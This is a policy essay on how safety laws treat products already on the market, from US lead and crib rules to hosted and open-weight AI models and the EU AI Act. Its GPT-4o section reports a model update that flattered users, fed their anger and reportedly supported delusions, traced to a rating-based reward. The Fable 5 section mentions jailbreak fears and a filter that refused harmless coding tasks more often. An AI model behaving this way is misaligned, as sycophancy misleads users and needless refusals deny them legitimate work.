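The U.S. Code also contains the recall power that Brown cited to Falvey, which covers toys over the lead limit even if they were lawful when sold. The CPSC must again hold a hearing and find that a recall is in the public interest, but it does not have to find a substantial risk of injury. So it could have ordered firms to take back toys that families had lawfully bought in 2008, though the lead limits did not require it to.

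Before 1981, the law required firms to buy back banned products. When the CPSC issued rules for the refunds in 1974, it called them the first mechanism for removing banned products from consumers' hands. Buyers could claim a refund only from the seller, and manufacturers did not have to help buyers without proof of purchase. If Congress had kept that system, the 2008 lead limits might have forced shops to refund toys that were lawful when sold.

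Recall orders apply to firms, so a parent can ignore the notice and keep the toy. But since August 2008 it has been illegal to sell a recalled product, even second-hand.

### Thrift shops and old library books

The lead limits applied to a family's old toys if they went back on sale. Before the limits took effect, the CPSC told thrift and consignment shops that they did not have to test or certify used goods, but could still face civil or criminal penalties for selling a product over the limit. The agency therefore advised them to avoid goods likely to contain lead, such as children's jewellery and painted wooden or metal toys, unless they had test results or other information showing that the goods met the limit.

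According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's guidance allowed resellers to test a product, refuse or discard it, ask the manufacturer about it, or rely on their own judgement. Resellers complained that they did not know how much they needed to know about a product to sell it. Testing was even less practical for them than for ordinary shops, because a thrift shop might have only one of each toy and no supplier to ask. Two days after the first limit took effect, a congressman introduced a Thrift Store Protection Act, and another bill in March would have exempted ordinary books.

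Books were a problem because printers had once used inks containing lead. The CPSC tested older children's books and found some from the 1970s and earlier that were over the limit. In its January 2010 report to Congress, quoted by Publishers Weekly, it acknowledged that this created problems for libraries as well as second-hand bookshops. The relief it had already given did not cover books printed before 1985. The act prohibited distributing products over the limit as well as selling them, so librarians could not be sure that lending older books was legal.

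In 2011 Congress exempted used children's products from the limits on lead in a product's material. The exemption covers goods that the seller, or an earlier owner, obtained for use rather than resale, and goods donated to charities. It treats anyone who lends or donates a product as a seller, so libraries can rely on it too. It does not cover children's metal jewellery, products that the seller or donor actually knows are over the limit, or anything else the CPSC excludes after a hearing. The phthalate limits and the ban on selling recalled goods still apply.

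The exemption, oddly, treats identical toys differently. A toy made in 2008 with 400 ppm of lead is still illegal to sell if it has been in a shop's stockroom ever since. If a family bought the same toy in 2008 and later gave it to a charity shop, the charity can sell it, provided that neither the family nor the charity knows about the lead. The hazard is the same in both cases, so the distinction makes more sense as a concession to sellers who can't easily check their goods than as a safety measure.

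### Cribs in child care centres and hotels

Section 104(c) of the CPSIA made it illegal for certain businesses to "provide for use" a crib, expressly including a used one, that did not meet the CPSC's new standards. A hotel could break this rule by putting an old crib in a guest's room, without selling anything. The section applied to manufacturers, shops, rental firms, child care centres, people who ran child care from their homes, and hotels, except hotels with five or fewer rooms whose owners lived there.

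The CPSC published the standards in the Federal Register (2010) on 28 December 2010, after a unanimous vote. Between November 2007 and April 2010 it had received reports of 147 deaths associated with full-size cribs or cribs of unknown size. Of these, 35 were related to the crib's structure, and in 34 of those a baby had become trapped. Drop sides, which slide down so that an adult can reach the baby, accounted for 18. The new standards effectively eliminated traditional drop sides and required stronger slats, more secure screws and a test that imitates a child shaking the crib.

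Manufacturers and shops had six months to comply with the crib rule, until 28 June 2011. Child care centres and hotels had until 28 December 2012 to replace the cribs they provided, but they could not sell their old ones after the June 2011 deadline. The rule originally gave rental firms six months too, but the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Stronger Crib Safety Standards are Now Required for Child Care Facilities Hotels* (2012) listed them among the businesses with the December 2012 deadline.

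The CPSC allowed the extra 18 months partly because of supply. Child care centres normally kept a crib for ten years and replaced about 77,000 a year, but they now needed at least 700,000. Hotels might need another 160,000. The combined total would be more than a third of the 2.4 million cribs American households bought each year. The two deadlines also meant that compliant cribs would be on sale before child care centres and hotels had to buy them.

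The CPSC estimated that replacing cribs, at about $500 each, would cost child care centres $387 million and hotels up to $80 million. One commenter had put the cost to child care centres as high as $600 million. A centre with four cribs would pay about $2,000, and one with 45 would pay $22,500. These figures somewhat overstate the added cost, because on a ten-year replacement cycle, centres would have replaced about a fifth of their cribs during those two years anyway.

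Child care centres objected that their staff watched sleeping babies and that many of their cribs were nearly new and had caused no trouble. The CPSC replied that it had no power to exempt them. It had much less evidence from child care centres than it had on cribs generally. It cited two reports of drop-side cribs breaking, without injuries, and at least 11 injuries that needed emergency treatment, usually after a child fell from a crib or struck it. The new standards dealt with falls mainly through warning labels, so replacing the cribs would probably not have prevented many of those injuries.

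The agency also recognised that the rule could make some children less safe. If centres raised their fees to pay for new cribs, some parents might turn to unregulated care. Others might switch to play yards, portable enclosures with mesh sides, which cost $100 to $200 and did not have to meet the crib standards.

Some centres asked how to check and repair the cribs they had. The CPSC answered that the only way to tell whether an existing crib met the new standards was to test it, which would destroy it. During earlier recalls, manufacturers had supplied parts to lock drop sides in place, but these repairs did not satisfy the new standards because a user could remove the parts.

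Families could keep their old cribs, but the advocacy group Kids In Danger told them in its *Update on New Crib Requirements for Childcare* (2012) that they could not resell or donate them. The ban on reselling fits the act, which covers anyone who "contracts to sell" a crib, but the act less clearly covers a parent who gives one to a neighbour.

Congress therefore did not try to reach every dangerous crib in use. Child care centres had perhaps 774,000 cribs, while households bought three times that number every year. But officials could find and inspect a child care centre or a hotel much more easily than a private bedroom, and parents who left a baby there had little control over the crib. These are both reasons to treat businesses differently from families, even though the CPSC had little evidence that cribs were more dangerous in child care centres than in homes.

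The CPSC called it "unprecedented" to make businesses that only used a product partly responsible for meeting a product standard, and said it was doing so because Congress required it. About 53,000 hotels and similar places might be affected. Many of them may not have known about the rule, and none had commented on it.

### What happens when the crib standards change?

The CPSC had adopted crib standards written by ASTM International, a private standards body, and some child care centres feared that they would have to replace their cribs again whenever ASTM revised those standards. In 2010 the agency told them that federal standards would not change automatically, because the CPSC would first have to propose a new rule and take comments.

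That reassurance lasted less than eight months, because in August 2011 the U.S. Congress amended the law so that ASTM's revisions become federal standards 180 days after ASTM notifies the CPSC, unless the agency sets a later date or decides within 90 days that the change does not improve safety. Without further protection, child care centres could have had to buy new cribs after each revision.

The same amendment provided that protection by making revisions apply only to businesses that make or import cribs, unless the CPSC finds that applying them to others is necessary to protect against "an unreasonable risk to health or safety". If it does, it must give those others at least 12 months to comply. Without such a finding, a child care centre that bought complying cribs in 2012 can keep using them after a revision, and a shop can sell its remaining stock. But neither can use or sell cribs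 that fail the original 2010 standards.

Congress thus kept the expensive first replacement of cribs but made further replacements the exception. It made a similar choice about the lead limits in the same act, but the crib clause is more flexible because the CPSC can apply a revision to older cribs without waiting for Congress if the danger justifies it.

### How later laws specify which goods they cover

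In 2022 Congress passed two product safety laws, three months apart, that treated existing stock in opposite ways. The *Safe Sleep for Babies Act of 2021* (2022) bans infant sleepers that slope by more than ten degrees and padded crib bumpers, "regardless of the date of manufacture". According to CPSC's *Safe Sleep for Babies Act Business Guidance*, the ban took effect on 12 November 2022 and makes it illegal to sell, distribute or import these products, or to make them for sale. Shops therefore had to remove existing stock.

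U.S. Congress' *Reese's Law* (2022) requires secure battery compartments, warning labels and child-resistant packaging for small round batteries that children can swallow and the products that use them, but only for products "manufactured or imported after the effective date". CPSC's *Button Cell and Coin Battery FAQs* gives that date as 12 February 2023 for the packaging. Shops could keep selling batteries already in the country by then, but batteries stockpiled abroad and imported later needed the new packaging.

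The packaging section of Reese's Law applies to any button or coin battery "sold, offered for sale, manufactured for sale". On their own, those words would probably cover existing stock, as similar words did in the phthalates case. But a separate section on effective dates limits the requirement to newly made or imported batteries, so no court had to decide whether existing stock was covered.

The rule on dressers that tip over also covers only new goods. CPSC's *Clothing Storage Units* states that the rule applies to units manufactured after 1 September 2023.

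None of these laws included the crib section's ban on providing a product for use. A parent who already had a sloping sleeper in November 2022 could legally keep it, and the CPSC would still have needed a recall to offer that parent a refund.

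## Are deployed AI models like stock on a shelf?

An open-weight model that its developer still offers for download is the closest thing in AI to stock on a shelf. A copy that someone has already downloaded is more like a toy at home. A hosted model resembles both, because its provider supplies it again with every request and can cut off new and existing users at the same time.

Stock on a shelf also runs out, so a rule that covers only toys made after a certain date leaves older toys on sale for only a limited time. But if a rule exempted AI models trained before a certain date, a developer could keep supplying those models to any number of people for as long as it liked.

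### Hosted models

Suppose a clinic pays to use a hosted model to summarise patients' letters. Each summary is like a new sale, so a rule based on the date of sale would cover the next summary just as it covers the next toy a shop sells.

A shop that obeyed the lead limits in February 2009 was left with unsold toys it had already paid for. A provider that withdraws an AI model has no unsold units. It loses future fees and may never recover the cost of training the model, but it keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters).

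The clinic, however, loses more than a toy's buyer would. The family that bought a toy car on 9 February 2009 could keep it, but the clinic can't use the model once the provider stops running it. Congress had to write a separate rule about cribs "provided for use" to get old cribs out of hotels. A ban on supplying a hosted model would end its use without a separate rule.

Products built on the model can stop working too when it is retired, whereas a toy still works after its factory closes. Make sells software that automates office tasks and relies partly on Claude models from the AI developer Anthropic. Its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they switched to another model.

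When a provider shuts down an AI model, researchers can't use a newer one to repeat the same experiments. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Of these, 20,575 used closed models (those whose weights aren't public) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, about a third of those papers relied on at least one model that its provider had shut down, so nobody could fully repeat their experiments through an official service.

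### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI showed in April 2025 how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many users complained, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had even supported delusions.

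OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to the model's training. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. The company did not test specifically for sycophancy before release. It released the update because its other tests had gone well and a small group of trial users had liked it, even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

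When Mattel recalled its toys in 2007, it depended on parents to read the notice and act on it. OpenAI replaced the faulty version for everyone in about a day, without users having to do anything. But this was an easy case, because the company still had the previous version ready and users had only a few days to get used to the update.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI found it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users told the company they needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

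On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had improved the personality of its newer models in response to the complaints, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the percentage counts all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it.

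The complaints show that withdrawing a model can hurt its users, but they are poor evidence that the model was safe, because customers may most want to keep the feature that a safety rule is meant to remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) calls the model's style people-pleasing, and OpenAI had withdrawn the April update because it took that trait too far.

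### The order to suspend Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend a model already in use. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order came three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter with the order.

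The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so it cut off everyone, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get round their safeguards). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" for that reason.

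The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* (The Decoder) reports that the company had added a filter that blocked the technique but also refused harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

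Anthropic's word "recalling" describes the result better than the procedure. The CPSC must offer a hearing before it orders a recall, whereas Anthropic complained that the government had given it no details in writing. Parents can also keep a recalled toy, a choice Fable 5's users did not have.

The order was an export control, which restricts who may receive a technology. It set no safety standard for Fable 5 to meet and gave no notice, whereas Congress gave toy companies six months. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within hours, but weak evidence of what a safety law with a fixed date would do. We can also learn little from it about how much withdrawing an older model would disrupt customers, because they had had only three days to build on Fable 5 and could still use Anthropic's other models.

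### How long hosted models stay in service

Providers already retire hosted models regularly. These examples come from the schedules of Google Cloud and OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and cover the services that other companies' software uses. The starting dates for Claude and GPT models come from the version names and may be slightly earlier than the release dates.

| Model | Release or version date | End of service | Months |
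|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | 24 May 2024 | 24 May 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |

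Anthropic set retirement dates between July 2025 and November 2026 for eleven Claude versions with a date in their names. Their time in service ranges from 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. Models can disappear from consumer products much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, whose main version dates from November 2025, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other companies can still use the model until April 2027, though.

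If these schedules continue, a manufacture-date rule would exempt most existing hosted models for only a year or two. But providers chose the schedules without such a rule. Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. If new models had to meet an expensive requirement and old ones did not, a provider would have a reason to keep the old ones running, just as a toy maker has a reason to stockpile before a deadline.

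The schedules also weaken the argument that a safety rule would impose an unusual burden on businesses that depend on a model. These businesses already have to switch models every year or two. OpenAI normally gives them at least six months' notice and Anthropic at least 60 days, and OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. But a rule that removed several providers' models on the same day would be harder to cope with, because fewer replacements might be available.

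Google closes a model to new customers a month before retiring it for everyone else. A legislature could draw the same distinction by closing an old model to new customers first and giving existing customers more time to switch. This would treat new customers like shoppers and existing ones like families who already own the toy.

A developer may not control every service that offers its model. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Claude on some services they run, and OpenAI sometimes sells customers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown. A law would have to cover these hosts as well as the developer, just as the lead limits covered shops as well as factories.

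A company can also keep a model after retiring it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again one day. Under a manufacture-date rule, a model re-released in 2030 would still count as old.

### Weights still offered for download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a new copy, as a shopper gets a new toy, so a rule based on the date of sale could require the developer to remove the download link. But the developer has no stock to sell off first, and each extra copy costs it almost nothing.

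Old open-weight models are still in heavy demand. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Total downloads of Meta's Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, although Meta had released few new ones since April 2025. That is about 25 million downloads a month, mostly of models at least several months old.

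By May 2026, people and programs had downloaded one popular version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, 152.4 million times. The basic 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, had been downloaded 31.2 million times. These totals run from release, so they do not show how many downloads were recent.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use the models. Automated software tests may download the same file many times, while a large company can serve all its customers from one download. Lambert and Brand removed unexplained spikes only from the data up to July 2025, so some of Llama's later growth may be noise.

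Other evidence suggests that many heavy users have switched to other models. In January 2025, Llama models handled 37.4 per cent of the open-model traffic reported by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By August, no Llama model was among the ten most used, so the reported share was zero. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes downloads that climb steeply after a launch and then level off. The safest conclusion is that old models remain easy to get and that many people or programs still download them, but nobody knows how many copies are running.

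Removing the developer's link would not always end the supply. Other people upload copies of popular models converted to run on home computers, and sites other than Hugging Face also offer them. A ban on supply would have to cover these people and websites too.

### Copies already downloaded

A downloaded copy is like a product in use. As Dong and colleagues point out, a provider cannot retire weights that someone runs locally, block them in a particular country or alter them remotely. The developer can publish a safer version, but the person with the old copy decides whether to install it. One exception is a phone maker that includes a model in its own software and can replace it in an update.

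Recalls also work less well for copies of a model than for toys. Each returned toy means one fewer in circulation, but a person who deletes a model can download it again from someone else, and a person who passes on a copy still has the original.

A law can reach a company's server more easily than a private laptop. A company that uses its downloaded copy of a model to answer customers' questions is supplying a hosted model, and a law could require it to stop. The crib rule similarly covered hotels and child care centres but not families at home.

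### One test for every copy

One good test of a model's weights covers every exact copy, whereas two toys from the same factory may contain different amounts of lead. Finding out whether old models comply should therefore be much cheaper than it was for old toys, but a serious flaw in one copy is also in all the others.

But a name is not enough to identify the version. By May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o without changing its name in ChatGPT, and Google offers names that automatically switch to a newer model. Dong and colleagues found that only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models in the papers they studied gave an exact version. A law that exempted "GPT-4o" as an existing model could also exempt later updates that nobody had tested when the law passed.

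Identical weights can also behave differently in different products. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt before it replaced the model, and Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new filter. A test of the weights alone would miss both changes. A legislature would have to decide whether its requirement applied to the weights or the whole service.

### Versions that others have fine-tuned

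Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, often on a company's own data. A law could treat a model that someone fine-tuned after its deadline as new, even if the original model was old. The candlewick ban similarly covered any candle made after its deadline, even if the maker had bought the wick earlier.

The comparison fails when the original model is shut down. A finished candle does not depend on the wick factory, but a fine-tuned model on OpenAI's computers shuts down with the model it is based on. A customer could therefore lose its own version because the original failed to meet a requirement.

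Some fine-tuned versions of open-weight models contain only the changes and need a copy of the original to run, but others are complete models that would keep working if the original disappeared from the internet. In February 2026, versions of Llama made up 11 per cent of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand counted, so developers were still building new models on old ones.

The age of a fine-tuned model is hard to define. If a law used the date of the original model, developers could keep building exempt products on a 2024 model indefinitely. If it used the date of the fine-tuning, a small company that slightly adjusted an old model might have to meet requirements designed for the original developer, without knowing how that developer had trained it. The law could avoid both problems by treating a model as new only after a substantial modification, but lawmakers would then have to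 decide how much change counts as substantial.

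## What does the EU's AI Act require of systems already on the market?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, applies its prohibitions to systems already on the market. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, mostly do not apply to existing systems unless the provider significantly changes their design. Older general-purpose models must comply two years later than new ones. Older systems that generate text, images, sound or video had four extra months to start marking their output.

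Most of the Act's rules for systems already on the market are in Article 111, which EU lawmakers amended in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. Lawmakers had fast-tracked it to postpone those requirements before they applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

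| Kind of AI | Counts as existing if on the market before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited systems | No exemption by date | Prohibitions apply from 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for the two newest |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Nothing until the design changes significantly |
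| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate content | 2 August 2026 | Marked output by 2 December 2026 |

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops AI and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses AI in its work.

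### Prohibited practices

The Act's first prohibitions, on practices such as social scoring, took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 111 exempts many older high-risk systems from the Act, but "without prejudice to" the prohibitions, which therefore apply even to systems older than the law.

The Omnibus added two prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Companies had 128 days to comply after the Omnibus took effect, whereas Congress gave toy companies 180 days to meet the phthalate limits.

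The prohibitions cover any app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs without their consent. They also cover an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus suggests training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or others report to them, as far as is reasonable given how they distribute the system. Less may therefore be expected of a provider that releases an open-weight model than of one that runs its model on a website it controls.

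A deployer breaks the new rules only by using a system to make the prohibited material. The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who runs an old undressing app at home would be subject to criminal law instead.

The prohibitions are harder to apply to older systems because they forbid "placing on the market", which the Act defines as making a system available in the EU for the first time. A provider that launched an app in 2025 could argue that it had already placed the app on the market before the prohibition began. Congress avoided this problem with phthalates by making it illegal to "offer for sale", which a shop does for as long as a toy is on the shelf.

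The provider's argument is probably wrong. The lawmakers cited the widespread use of such apps as a reason for the change, so they can hardly have meant to exempt them. The duty to correct reported misuse also makes sense only after an app is released. But the prohibitions are too new for a court to have settled the point.

Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, called the prohibition on non-consensual images "a good rule" that closed a real gap. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, was more doubtful. It warned that broad drafting could harm consensual sexual expression and argued that providers should not be liable merely because someone bypassed their safeguards. The final text partly addresses the second concern, because safeguards can be adequate if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of abuse. EDRi also complained that European companies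 can still export systems they are barred from selling in the EU.

### High-risk systems

The high-risk requirements concern how a provider manages risks, chooses training data, documents the system and allows for human oversight, among other things. The provider must assess whether a new system complies before releasing it.

The Omnibus postponed these requirements by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and policing. It postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

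Delaying the requirements also enlarged the exemption. The original Article 111 exempted high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. According to Abreu Advogados (2026), the Commission proposed moving that date to 2 December 2027. In the final law, the cut-off is the date the requirements start to apply, which is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A medical device with high-risk AI that reaches the market in July 2028 will therefore be exempt, although it would have missed the original cut-off by almost two years.

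The exemption has no end date for private users, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) gives the date as 31 December 2030, which is the Act's deadline for AI in the EU's large databases, such as those on visas and asylum.

A system loses the exemption if its design changes significantly after the cut-off. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, equate such a change with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in its first compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This test is awkward to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a compliance assessment.

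Suppose a company releases a hiring tool in 2027, built on another developer's hosted model. If the developer retires that model in 2028, the company must switch to a new one. It is unclear under the amended article whether the switch counts as a significant change. If it does, many such tools will lose their exemption within a year or two; otherwise, the company could replace the part that judges applicants and still be exempt.

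### One unit before the deadline

Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a system counts as already on the market if its provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the cut-off. The provider can then keep supplying other units of "the same type and model" without meeting the high-risk requirements or getting extra certification, as long as the design stays the same.

This goes much further than letting old stock sell out. Suppose a manufacturer sells its first scanner with high-risk AI on 1 August 2028. It could still build and sell an identical scanner in 2035. Under a manufacture-date rule, it could sell only the scanners it had finished before the deadline. If Congress had written the lead limits in the European way, a manufacturer that sold one toy car on 9 February 2009 could have kept making that model indefinitely, with 800 ppm of lead in its axles.

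According to the Commission's general guide, EU product law usually treats each unit as a separate product with its own date of placing on the market, even when a factory makes thousands of them. A new unit must therefore meet the current rules even if its design is old. The recital makes an exception for high-risk AI.

The recital probably changes less for hosted software. A provider that opens a hiring website to customers makes the system available for the first time then, and it doesn't produce a new copy for each customer who joins later. The provider could therefore have argued, even without the recital, that the whole service was exempt. The recital strengthens that argument, although the word "unit" describes a scanner more naturally than a website.

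The rule for further units appears only in the recital. Article 111 refers to systems "that have been placed on the market", which could mean either individual units or a whole model. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article. A court would probably follow this one, because the lawmakers used it to explain which meaning they intended. Falvey's opinions had much less authority, since neither Congress nor the commissioners had approved them.

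The recital is less clear about changes. It first requires the design to remain "unchanged", but then says a "significant change" ends the exemption. Because Article 111 also refers to significant changes, a provider can presumably fix a small fault without losing the exemption.

### Does the exemption reward early release?

Critics attacked the exemption before the Omnibus became law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole", as Soares reported in April 2026. He said the timetable encouraged companies to release high-risk systems early, particularly the riskier ones, "because those are the ones that have most obligations".

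Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if a provider released it before 2 December 2027 and no one substantially altered it. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies lobbying, expected that much of the high-risk AI released before the deadline would never have to comply. He thought some companies might "quickly push risky AI systems onto the market" to avoid the cost of compliance. In June, EDRi called the delay a "counter-productive incentive".

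These are predictions, and the critics did not name a company that had brought a release forward. But their reasoning is sound, and the rule on further units strengthens it. To benefit from a manufacture-date rule, a toy maker has to make and store every toy before the deadline, and the CPSC can forbid stockpiling. A provider of high-risk AI needs only one lawful sale of each model before the deadline, and Article 111 does not forbid rushing a release to meet it.

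The incentive is weaker for a company that expects to keep improving its product. A hurried first version is exempt only while its design stays much the same, so the company would lose the exemption if it improved the product substantially. The exemption is most valuable for systems that change little, such as AI built into a machine that a hospital uses for ten years. Vranken's prediction that much high-risk AI will never have to comply may be right for such products but not for online software.

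In the original Act's recitals, lawmakers justified the exemption by citing legal certainty, time to adapt and the continued use of systems that people already rely on. In the Omnibus, they added that providers needed more time and a clearer rule, and that enforcing the requirements before standards existed would have raised costs considerably. The EU's two data protection bodies accepted the grounds for postponing the requirements but were concerned about the effect on fundamental rights, according to Abreu Advogados. They also asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency, according to Pingen.

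The missing standards are a good reason to postpone the requirements, but not to exempt older systems permanently, because their providers can also use the standards once they exist. The need for continuity is a better reason, since a hospital may be unable to replace a scanner quickly, but it applies only to scanners already in hospitals, not to one built in 2035. The strongest argument for exempting new units is probably that the manufacturer saves money by keeping one production line and one set of documents. However, it would save as much under an exemption that ended after a few more years of production.

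### General-purpose models released before August 2025

General-purpose models can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on them. Under the Act, their providers must document how they made the models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

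These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model counts as on the market once people in the EU can reach it over a network, download it or use it within an app, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

In practice, older models get one extra year rather than two, because the Commission could not fine the provider of a new model until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to recall a model from the market.

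Some duties are hard to meet for a model that already exists. For example, its provider may not have kept full records of the training data. The European Commission (2025) addressed this problem in guidelines published two weeks before the duties began. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must instead disclose and justify each such case in their copyright policy and their summary of the training content. The law firm Orrick noted in *EU Commission* (2025) that the final guidelines were more explicit than the draft about what providers had to do for older models.

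This is a sensible way to handle a legal requirement for records that nobody can recreate. The public learns that the information is missing, and the provider can keep the model on the market. But the provider is the first to judge what is disproportionate, and it knows much more than the regulator about how hard the records would be to recover.

The relief also appears narrower than a general exemption from safety work. Providers must explain any gaps in two documents about copyright and training content, which suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of duties about data. A provider can still test an old model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft, and the passage on older models does not excuse it from doing so. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

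Updates don't turn an older general-purpose model into a new one. Under the guidelines, a model dates from its main training run, and the provider's later work counts as part of the same model, as the trade site PPC Land reported. OpenAI could therefore update GPT-4o after August 2025 without losing the extra time. For high-risk systems, by contrast, a significant change ends the exemption. The more generous treatment of updates to general-purpose models matters less because those models must all comply by 2027 anyway.

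A company that fine-tunes another company's model usually does not become its provider either. The European Commission sets the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the fine-tuning would have to use more than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A company that passes the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

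Providers will have retired many older hosted models before the deadline, so the deadline matters more for open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. Their developers can publish a summary of the training content without changing the copies people have already downloaded.

### Marking AI-generated content

Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video have had to mark the output, for example with watermarks or metadata, so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, and a voluntary code on marking is available.

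Systems on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had originally proposed 2 February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025), but lawmakers shortened the extra time from six months to four. They said providers needed some time to adapt without disrupting the market.

A provider that launched an image generator on 1 August 2026 had four months to start marking its images, while one that launched on 3 August had to mark them from the first day. Both have had the same duty since December, so a company could gain very little by rushing its release. Releasing a high-risk system early, however, can exempt it indefinitely.

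### Bans and standards in Europe and America

The AI Act's prohibitions cover existing systems, but its high-risk requirements mostly don't. US law similarly distinguishes between bans and standards. The lead ban covered existing stock, whereas the inventory exception normally protects such stock from a new safety standard.

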